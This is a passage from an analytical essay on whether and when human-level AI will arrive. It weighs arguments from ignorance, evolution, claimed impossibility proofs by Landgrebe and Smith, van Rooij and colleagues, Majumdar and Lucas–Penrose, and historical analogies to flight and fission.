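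In the published version of Chalmers's argument, "absent defeaters" means that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be a defeater, and so could a ban on AI research or a general loss of interest in it. Chalmers thought the last two kinds, in which people or machines choose not to continue, were the most likely. One critic who heard an early version of the argument took the phrase more broadly, to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion nearly empty.

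A missing scientific idea is not a defeater in this sense, because people who lack the idea lack the capacity itself. If human-level AI requires a discovery that nobody will make for 400 years, the second premise of each argument is false even with the qualification "absent defeaters". That qualification therefore does not cover most of what sceptics mean by a barrier. Chalmers wrote that opponents of an intelligence explosion should say exactly where the case for it fails, and that proponents should argue that no obstacle or defeater will prevent it.

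The two arguments give good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, and some reason to think it will arrive eventually. To conclude that it will arrive soon, people often add that researchers have looked for a barrier and not found one.

### When a failed search is evidence

"No barrier is known, so there is probably none" is an argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks have long listed such arguments as fallacies, with examples like "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". But scientists often use the same form of argument, as when they conclude that a drug is safe because extensive trials have found no side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some versions are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak because of their particular premises and conclusions.

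Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the equations for this analysis. The strength of the argument depends on how probable the conclusion was beforehand and on how good the search was. A good search would probably find the thing if it were there (high sensitivity) and seldom reports something that isn't there. Failing to detect a ghost is weak evidence against ghosts, because we have no reason to think our instruments could detect one.

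Another example from the same paper is closer to the argument about barriers. The organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, you have learned nothing about whether Smith is coming. If everyone has replied, he is coming. In between, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. When Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments of this form, the ratings averaged 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10, but 6.16 when the evidence was a library's electronic catalogue. A list of known barriers to AI supports a conclusion about unknown ones only to the extent that the list is likely to be complete.

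Hahn and colleagues also discuss the complaint that someone who argues from ignorance is "shifting the burden of proof". They reply that this complaint assumes the argument is weak without explaining why. If a failed search is good evidence, the person who cites it has met her burden. So a sceptic who accuses an optimist of shifting the burden still has to explain why the search for barriers was poor.

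For the absence of a known barrier to count as evidence, someone must also have looked for one. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If you look for tracks and see none, you have evidence that no bear has visited. You have no such evidence if you don't look, or if a friend is covering up every track as you look. Most AI researchers work on improving systems and meet obstacles only as they go, so their silence about an obstacle further ahead may be closer to not having looked.

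### The formula

Let b be the probability, before any search, that there is a barrier that would delay human-level AI well past the date in question. Let d be the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it exists. If they never report a barrier that isn't there, the probability that one exists although they have found none is:

P(barrier | none found) = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b).

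If b = 0.5, then 50 of 100 possible worlds have a barrier and 50 don't. If d is 0.2, researchers find the barrier in 10 of the 50 worlds that have one and miss it in the other 40. That leaves 90 worlds where nobody has found a barrier, and 40 of them, or about 44%, have one. If d is 0.9, researchers miss the barrier in only 5 worlds, and the probability that one exists when none has been found falls to 5 in 55, or about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, as are those in the table.

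| Probability before the search (b) | After a poor search (d = 0.2) | After a fair search (d = 0.5) | After a good search (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |

If a search had probability d of finding a barrier that exists, its failure multiplies the odds of a barrier by 1 − d. When d is 20%, the odds fall only to 0.8 times their earlier value, which changes almost nobody's mind. Two people who agree that no barrier is known can therefore reasonably disagree widely about how likely one is, either because they started with different prior probabilities b or because they disagree about d.

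The formula ignores false detections, but people in AI often announce barriers that turn out not to exist. If researchers were equally likely to report a barrier whether or not one existed, neither their reports nor their silence would be evidence of whether there was one.

### Would researchers recognise a barrier before reaching it?

When engineers find no fault in a bridge design, that is good evidence that the bridge will stand, because they have a theory of loads and materials and have built many bridges like it. Nobody has built a human-level AI, and no accepted theory lists what one needs, so if a design lacked something essential, probably no one could identify what was missing.

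The history of the field also suggests a low d. Chalmers describes how the pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions and were then disappointed. He adds that many of these predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time. The pioneers saw no barrier between their method and success, even though one existed. Researchers now know much more and have far more systems to experiment on, so d may have risen, but nobody has a good way to measure by how much.

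It also depends on the kind of barrier. Researchers can predict a shortage of data or electricity years ahead by comparing supply with expected demand, and they might find a logical barrier by proving a theorem. But a missing idea is hard to notice in advance, because describing exactly what is missing is often most of the work of having the idea. Researchers might learn that they lacked one only when larger systems stopped improving. Sceptics about language models usually have this kind of barrier in mind, and for it a figure nearer 0.2 than 0.9 seems reasonable.

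Optimists sometimes reply that if something is missing, someone in a large and well-funded field will find it. That may well be true, but this forecast does not show that researchers already have every idea they need, and anyone who makes it still has to say how long it will take to find what is missing.

The same reasoning weakens an argument sceptics often make, that human-level AI must be distant because nobody has shown how to build it. If researchers are bad at seeing barriers in advance, they are probably also bad at seeing when there are none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that existing methods are sufficient, and a 20% chance that researchers would have shown this by now if they were. The absence of a demonstration should lower her estimate only to about 26%.

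### Barriers that fell

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, could not do. A network with a single layer cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The result still holds for that design, but a network with an extra layer can do it, and in the 1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train such networks. The board game Go was another well-known obstacle, because it has far too many positions for a computer to search and nobody could write a good rule for judging them. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned to judge positions from human games and from playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Many earlier systems also needed people to label training examples by hand. Developers of language models avoided most of this work by training the models to predict the next word of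 ordinary text.

These cases show that a named barrier often blocks only one method, so naming a new one is weak evidence that progress will stop. They do not show that every barrier will be overcome, because a list of overcome barriers leaves out any that remain, and people can always say that those will be overcome later. Nor do the cases show that barriers are overcome quickly. More than a decade passed between the perceptron proofs and the wide use of networks to which the proofs did not apply. A barrier that lasts fifteen years would prevent human-level AI from arriving within ten, just as a permanent one would.

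### Candidates that people still name

One current candidate for a barrier is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. After that, the model can use new information only while it is in the text the model is processing. Some sceptics argue that further training can't turn a system that began by imitating text into a true continual learner, and that developers would have to design one differently from the start. Others reply that the freeze is largely a business decision, because developers replace their models every few months, and customers whose copies had kept learning separately would have to start again with each new version. They also point out that the training of current models already goes beyond imitation. Both sides agree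 that today's products lack continual learning, but they disagree about whether adding it requires a new idea, and neither has strong evidence.

A second possible barrier is sample efficiency. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The practical worry is that a new employee may need to see a task five or ten times, while a system that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. Near-maximum scores on the first version of ARC are some evidence that this matters less than it seems, if they reflect robust competence. A slow learner can also be useful if developers train it once and copy it. One prominent doubter, who thinks several ideas are still missing, takes the need for huge amounts of data as a sign that today's systems may lack whatever lets people both learn quickly and invent new concepts, though not as strong evidence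 that AGI is far away.

The third is physical grounding, the idea that a system needs a body, or at least direct contact with the world, to understand it. Several commentators on *The Singularity* raised such worries. Chalmers replied that if embodiment and culture are essential, engineers can build them in by giving an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems for company, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain. This is a good answer to the claim that grounding makes human-level AI impossible, but a much weaker one about timing, because building these things in is the reason for the third century in his timetable. Language models' exam and olympiad results show that at least the abilities tested there do not require a body. Whether human-level AI requires one depends partly on whether the definition includes physical work.

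None of the three looks like a permanent barrier, but any of them could cause a long delay. The claim that no barrier is known is therefore true only in the sense that researchers know of several possible barriers but have not established that any of them will hold.

### What evolution proves

Some optimists argue that there cannot be many very hard obstacles left, because evolution overcame all of them by trial and error. The usual objection is that evolution's success shows that intelligence can be found, but not how much searching it takes. Similarly, one person's lottery win does not show that another person will win by next year.

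In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this objection and divide the evolution argument into two versions. In the first, engineers copy evolution's method by running a similar process on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward simulation would remain out of reach even if computing power grew at its historical rate for another century. Shortcuts would reduce the computation needed, but they could not say whether by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Some shortcuts might also remove whatever made the original process succeed.

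In the second version, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers solve it some other way. This version needs the premise that engineers can soon do what was not very hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this premise has to come from outside the argument. Someone confident enough in engineers would expect them to succeed even if the problem had been extremely hard for evolution, and would not need the evolution argument.

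Both versions also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and our own existence may be poor evidence for that. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who can ask which hypothesis is true lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. If we were certain to observe that intelligence evolved on our planet under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation is not evidence for one over the other.

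### Replies to the selection effect

Whether this reasoning is correct depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so you should be about 99% confident of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like you. That makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this effect, so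 heads and tails end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption almost eliminates the selection effect. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so on this assumption our existence is strong evidence that it does. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this reply. However, the assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance of a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Many people will not want to settle a question about biology with a principle that overrides almost any evidence.

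The self-sampling assumption leaves the selection effect in place, but the effect does not apply to some evidence. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but not that it also evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. This makes it unlikely that the steps from the first nervous systems to brains like theirs needed extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the first nervous system may still have been a fluke. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, and the brains of octopuses or crows may work in a way that could not be extended that far.

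The timing of evolution provides further evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom draw on an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines people trying to pick a row of locks within an hour, some of which usually take much longer. The few who succeed tend to finish close to the deadline, and the more hard locks there are, the closer they finish. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared. If our evolution had needed seven very improbable steps, only about 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours did. This counts against dozens or hundreds of such steps, and makes it likely that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the physicist Brandon Carter argued that because intelligence appeared so late in Earth's habitable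 period, it probably takes far longer than that period to evolve on a typical planet.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolution argument without destroying it. Chalmers gives the argument a secondary role, behind the argument from emulation, because he accepts that worries about complexity and selection cast doubt on it. Even without the selection effect, the evidence would show only that evolution can usually produce intelligence on a planet with life, given billions of years and an enormous number of animals. Human engineers might take ten years or three hundred to solve a problem that difficult.

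## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible or intractable

A sceptic who says there is a barrier to human-level AI takes on a burden of proof, which a valid proof from accepted premises would fully meet. Anyone who followed the proof would have to give human-level AI a probability of zero, however likely it had seemed before. Several writers claim to have proved something close to this, either that human-level AI is impossible or that building it is intractable, meaning that no method could succeed in a realistic amount of time. Even a valid proof is no more certain than its least certain premise, so the premises deserve the closest look.

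### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the view that AGI is mathematically impossible, and not merely distant or difficult. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
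3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour of such a system.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They are strict materialists, so they do not claim that the mind is anything beyond the physical organism.

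The formal core of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, who writes on the foundations of economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% of her wealth every two rounds, or about 5% a round, so almost everyone who keeps playing is eventually ruined.

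Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Developers estimate how often a system will err in future by measuring how often it errs on a sample of data. They assume that future data will come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case will turn up equally often, and the estimate is reliable only if this is true. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always meet data unlike its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

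But the lack of a guarantee does not show that the system will fail. People who learned to drive in Paris have no guarantee of coping in Rome, but most do. Non-ergodicity also does not by itself make a process unpredictable. Suppose someone picks at random either a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails, and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because half the tosses are heads over many games, but all or none are heads within any one game. Anyone who has seen a single toss can still predict the rest of that game. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then the difficulty must come from some other property of those systems, which a theorem about ergodicity does not cover.

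The second step is also too weak to support the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, yet computers give useful weather forecasts several days ahead. They allow for partial models, such as language models that produce mostly correct syntax, though they add that these miss some fundamental principles of syntax. People's understanding of the world is also partial and approximate. The argument would need to show that no partial model could ever perform as well as people do, but it sets no limit on how good a partial model can be.

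### "Brains are physical, so a computer can simulate them"

The usual objection to any impossibility claim is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system, which is the idea behind Chalmers's emulation argument. The strongest form of this objection relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the objection.

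One is that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. This is correct, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the principle to prove that human-level AI is possible. But Landgrebe and Smith claim to have a proof themselves, and removing an objection to their conclusion does not establish it.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that the principle assumes we already have the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can do this. However, Chalmers's argument needs only an approximate simulation, and engineers might build an intelligent system without copying a brain at all. Evolution produced brains without using equations. Landgrebe and Smith end by describing the models as unobtainable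 "in practice", which is a much weaker claim than mathematical impossibility and could be overturned by better instruments or methods.

Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But the same is true of the person whose brain is simulated. A simulation that could hold a conversation, learn a trade and deal with surprises as well as that person would be human-level AI, whether or not it could predict the future.

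Other critics point to rising test scores. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable, often because the questions or answers have leaked into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this set. OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to limit such leaks, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith add that the newer problems were also harder, which explains part of the gap.

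This is a good reason to distrust a particular score, although some of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a score too low. It doesn't support the impossibility claim, as Landgrebe and Smith say themselves. They do make a testable prediction that constantly renewed tests of unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, since 23% on problems chosen to limit leaks is well above zero, and most long questions that people type into a chatbot have never appeared before. The weaker claim that machines will always cope with novelty less well than people is still an open forecast rather than a proven result.

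### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, so a machine could in principle have it. But they claim to prove that nobody could produce such a machine in a feasible amount of time by training it on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. She has to find a program, no larger than the memory she has available, that satisfies:

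Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She does not have to find such a program every time, but her chance of finding one must be non-negligible in the same sense.

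Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Increasing the size from 10 to 100 multiplies the time by a thousand if the time grows as the cube of the size, but by about 10²⁷ if the time doubles with each unit of size.

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs, each containing a string of bits and one further bit, and is promised that either some small, efficient program always predicts the further bit from the string, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist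 Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues would give the method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviours". They would run it many times, test each resulting program on new pairs and keep the best one. If the best program did noticeably better than guessing, a predictive program must exist; otherwise, there is very probably none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

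Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because nobody has tested them rigorously enough.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

The problem is the step where the strings of bits become "situations". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning as a problem about human behaviour, but their reduction needs a method that works on any distribution a computer could efficiently sample from. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

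Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone playing chess nearly always makes legal moves, and photographs of natural scenes have shapes built from smaller shapes. But the theorem's conditions also allow a distribution in which every "behaviour" is a cryptographic scrambling of the "situation". No known method could learn that distribution quickly, but people do not generally behave like that. The reduction does establish that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a small program could produce, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

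Guerzhoy shows how serious the gap is by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. Every step of the proof works as before, so the proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet AlexNet learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

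AlexNet succeeded partly because its designers chose a network whose structure suited images. Such a structure gives a network an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No bias suits every problem, but engineers need only one that suits theirs. Nobody knows whether a bias good enough for human-level AI exists or whether anyone will find it, and the theorem does not help answer either question.

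Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including one that encrypts a message. Guerzhoy replies that the algorithm may be easier to learn if the data include the person's written working. If the data leave out a secret key, no machine could learn to predict the encrypted message, but neither could another person, and we do not consider people less intelligent for that.

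A system can also be human-level without being human-like. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program that does what people would do. Chess programs beat every human player, often with moves that people would not have made. A similar system for the full range of cognitive tasks would count as human-level AI even if psychologists found it useless as a model of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly want psychologists to stop using AI systems as such models, and that advice may be sound whether or not the theorem applies.

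They are also right that an engineer can't infer from "possible in principle" that success is inevitable. Anyone who says that more data and computing power will inevitably produce human-level AI must give some reason to think that the abilities it requires are learnable. The progress of language models is evidence for this, but not proof. In 2026, Van Rooij and Guest were still calling AI systems decoys based on the theorem. To support that claim, they would need to show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no method can learn quickly.

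Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite. If the theorem raised a reader's probability that human-level AI is out of reach from 20% to 60%, his reply is a reason to return to 20%, not to zero.

### What nobody can certify

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) asks whether "this system is an AGI" is a meaningful statement. The paper treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. A system counts as an AGI relative to these if it satisfies nine conditions, which include succeeding on most tasks, adapting quickly to new ones, combining skills, and accurately estimating its chance of success.

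This definition almost immediately implies that a system can be an AGI relative to one mix of tasks and not relative to another. Majumdar also argues that even a tiny change in the mix can make a system stop being an AGI, but his theorem does not prove this. If the definition lets a system fail 10% of the time, the theorem applies only to changes that affect more than 10% of the mix. A smaller change could disqualify a system that already failed almost 10% of the time, but not one that had never failed.

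Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they do not specify the tasks involved. This supports the earlier point that a claim about timing needs a definition, but it does not favour a late date over an early one. The forecast "By 2035, a system will do 95% of the jobs that people did remotely in 2025, at no greater cost" specifies most of what he asks for and could turn out to be true. He also says that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, since they too are good at some mixes of tasks and bad at others. If so, a machine can match people without being general in any absolute sense.

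He uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can examine the code of an arbitrary system and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI. The theorem applies to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. For example, a program that first runs a computation and then behaves like an AGI is an AGI only if the computation finishes. A perfect certifier could therefore be used to determine which computations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

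This is a limit on certifying AGI, not on building it. The proof assumes that some system satisfies the definition, because Rice's theorem would not apply otherwise. It also does not rule out certifying a particular system. No program can decide for every piece of code whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers have written sorting programs and proved that they work.

The proof also fits poorly with the resource budget in Majumdar's definition, because Turing's result depends on programs that may run forever. If every system must stop within a fixed limit, and there are only finitely many tasks, a certifier could in principle run the system on all of them and work out how often it succeeds. In practice, the certifier would test a sample. If a system succeeded on 950 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the agreed mix, its true success rate would very probably be within about 1.5 percentage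 points of 95%.

Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they require an AI to certify that it or its successor is an AGI. But developers already replace models with better ones based on test results, without such certification, and an AI that designed its successor could do the same.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that cannot be proved from them. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true, so no computer working from such axioms could equal the human mind. Roger Penrose later developed the argument and combined it with his proposal about quantum processes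 in the brain. The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave early on, is that Gödel proved only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent. A computer can prove that too. To assert the statement itself, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent, and there is no reason to think she would know this for a system complicated enough to match everything she can do. Her own reasoning may not be consistent either, since mathematicians make mistakes, and a computer that is allowed to make mistakes is not bound by the theorem in the way the argument requires.

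### Would the proof also rule out people?

A valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. So if the premises of a claimed proof also imply that human brains can't be intelligent, or that machines can't do something they already do, at least one premise is false. This test doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it works only if the premises apply to the brain or machine in question.

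The test is decisive against the hardness proof of van Rooij and colleagues. Children, who learn to behave as people do from a limited number of examples, can serve as a test case, as can the photographs that machines already label. If evolution gave children a head start by shaping their brains for the task, that head start is an inductive bias, which engineers may also be able to supply. The proof wrongly assumes that a method able to learn human behaviour could also learn any other pattern that a computer could produce.

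The test works only partly against Landgrebe and Smith. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which they call intelligence. A physical system can therefore cope with a non-ergodic world, so they must give up the premise that nothing can do so without an adequate mathematical model of it. They can avoid this result by saying that the premise was only ever about computers, because brains do not run algorithms. The test cannot refute this narrower premise. But they would then have to explain why a computer needs an adequate model when a brain does not, and their theorem about averages does not explain it.

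Majumdar's undecidability theorem passes the test because it is about certification. Intelligent people exist even though no program could certify the intelligence of every possible brain from a description of it. The test rules out only the further premise that nobody can build what nobody can certify, which a sceptic might add but Majumdar does not state.

The test does not work on Lucas and Penrose's argument. The argument's central premise is that mathematicians can do something no computer can, so it does not apply to human brains, and nothing computers have done so far directly contradicts it. Anyone who rejects the argument has to attack that premise, as Putnam did by asking how the mathematician knows that the axioms are consistent.

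## Arguments from analogy, from flight and fission to the brain

Without a proof either way, people turn to precedents. Optimists point out that eminent scientists dismissed powered flight and atomic energy shortly before engineers achieved them, while sceptics cite the alchemists, who also believed they were making progress. Philosophers have developed tests for how much such arguments from analogy can support.

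### How philosophers judge an analogy

An argument from analogy is an inference from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Because the two cases share some features, a further feature of the source is taken to be probably true of the target as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

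John Maynard Keynes introduced three terms for describing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed the theory further in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. Reid tried to infer life, which was part of the neutral analogy, from the positive analogy.

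Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an inference. The relations "same colour as" among swans and "same length as" among lines follow the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of equal length do. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally related to the inferred one in the source. She also rejected any analogy in which the target is known to lack something essential to the source.

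The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced these requirements with two broader ones. The first is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, which can be statistical or mathematical instead of causal. The second is a reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. Benjamin Franklin met both requirements in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as its crooked path and its ability to melt metals, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by points, but they reliably occurred together in the laboratory. Reid, by contrast, knew of only one inhabited planet, so he could not tell whether moons or rotation had anything to do with life.

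The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". Calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. Most analogies about AI support only the claim that a conclusion deserves investigation, but people often use them as if they supported a claim about its probability.

### Two famous dismissals

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

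The other story concerns Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could trigger the same reaction in another nucleus, and the reaction would grow by itself.

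Flight and AI are alike in that nature had already produced what engineers wanted, no law of physics forbade it, and capable people were working on it. But anyone could see whether a machine had flown. In 1901 the Wrights also measured the lift of about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, whereas AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of lift.

The inference from expert doubt to early success fails Bartha's first requirement because, in the source cases, the doubt had no connection with how soon success came. Experts also rightly dismissed perpetual motion machines. People retell Rutherford's dismissal more often than the many correct ones because he was wrong. Suppose that experts dismiss 60% of the technologies that will arrive within twenty years and 90% of those that will not. A dismissal is then still evidence against early arrival, and it should lower an estimate of its probability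 from 30% to about 22%.

The stories do refute one argument that human-level AI is far away, which is that no route will appear soon if the leading experts see none. Rutherford was right that experimenters using the methods of his day spent far more energy bombarding atoms than they got back, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another method. Someone could make the same mistake by inferring from the limits of language models that human-level AI is far away.

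Even so, the first reactor ran only in 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea. He hadn't known which element would work, and chemists in Berlin didn't discover the fission of uranium until December 1938. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, draws a more cautious lesson from both cases in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He observes that people foresaw flight and nuclear weapons but not when they would arrive. Some said two years beforehand that success was fifty years away, and others had promised it decades too early.

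### Alchemy, and climbing a tree to reach the moon

The best-known analogies suggesting that strong AI is far off come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and this encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus also complained that, by the standards of progress in AI, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

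The tree analogy meets Bartha's first requirement very well. A climber gets closer to the moon with every branch, but trees end, and nothing he learns on the way up helps him go further. The difficulty is with the second. We know the tree is too short because we know its height and the distance to the moon. As with the dam in Abram's analogy, nobody can make the corresponding measurements for AI, so saying that language models are a tree assumes the conclusion the analogy is supposed to prove.

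The analogy is still a useful warning that higher test scores do not necessarily bring human-level AI any closer. Dreyfus criticized programs that relied mainly on symbols and hand-written rules, and he was largely right about their limits. But just as the height of a tree does not limit a rocket, the limits of those programs did not determine what neural networks could do.

Alchemy is a better analogy for delay than for impossibility. No chemical process turns lead into gold, but Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen by bombarding it with particles, and physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements. The alchemists' goal was possible, but their methods could not achieve it, and several centuries passed before anyone found one that could.

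Sceptics can also point to technologies that arrived late or have not arrived at all. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, within two decades. In 2022 a fusion experiment in California became the first to release more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released. Like the optimist's list, this one is selective, because it leaves out the technologies that arrived on time.

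### What fission had and intelligence lacks

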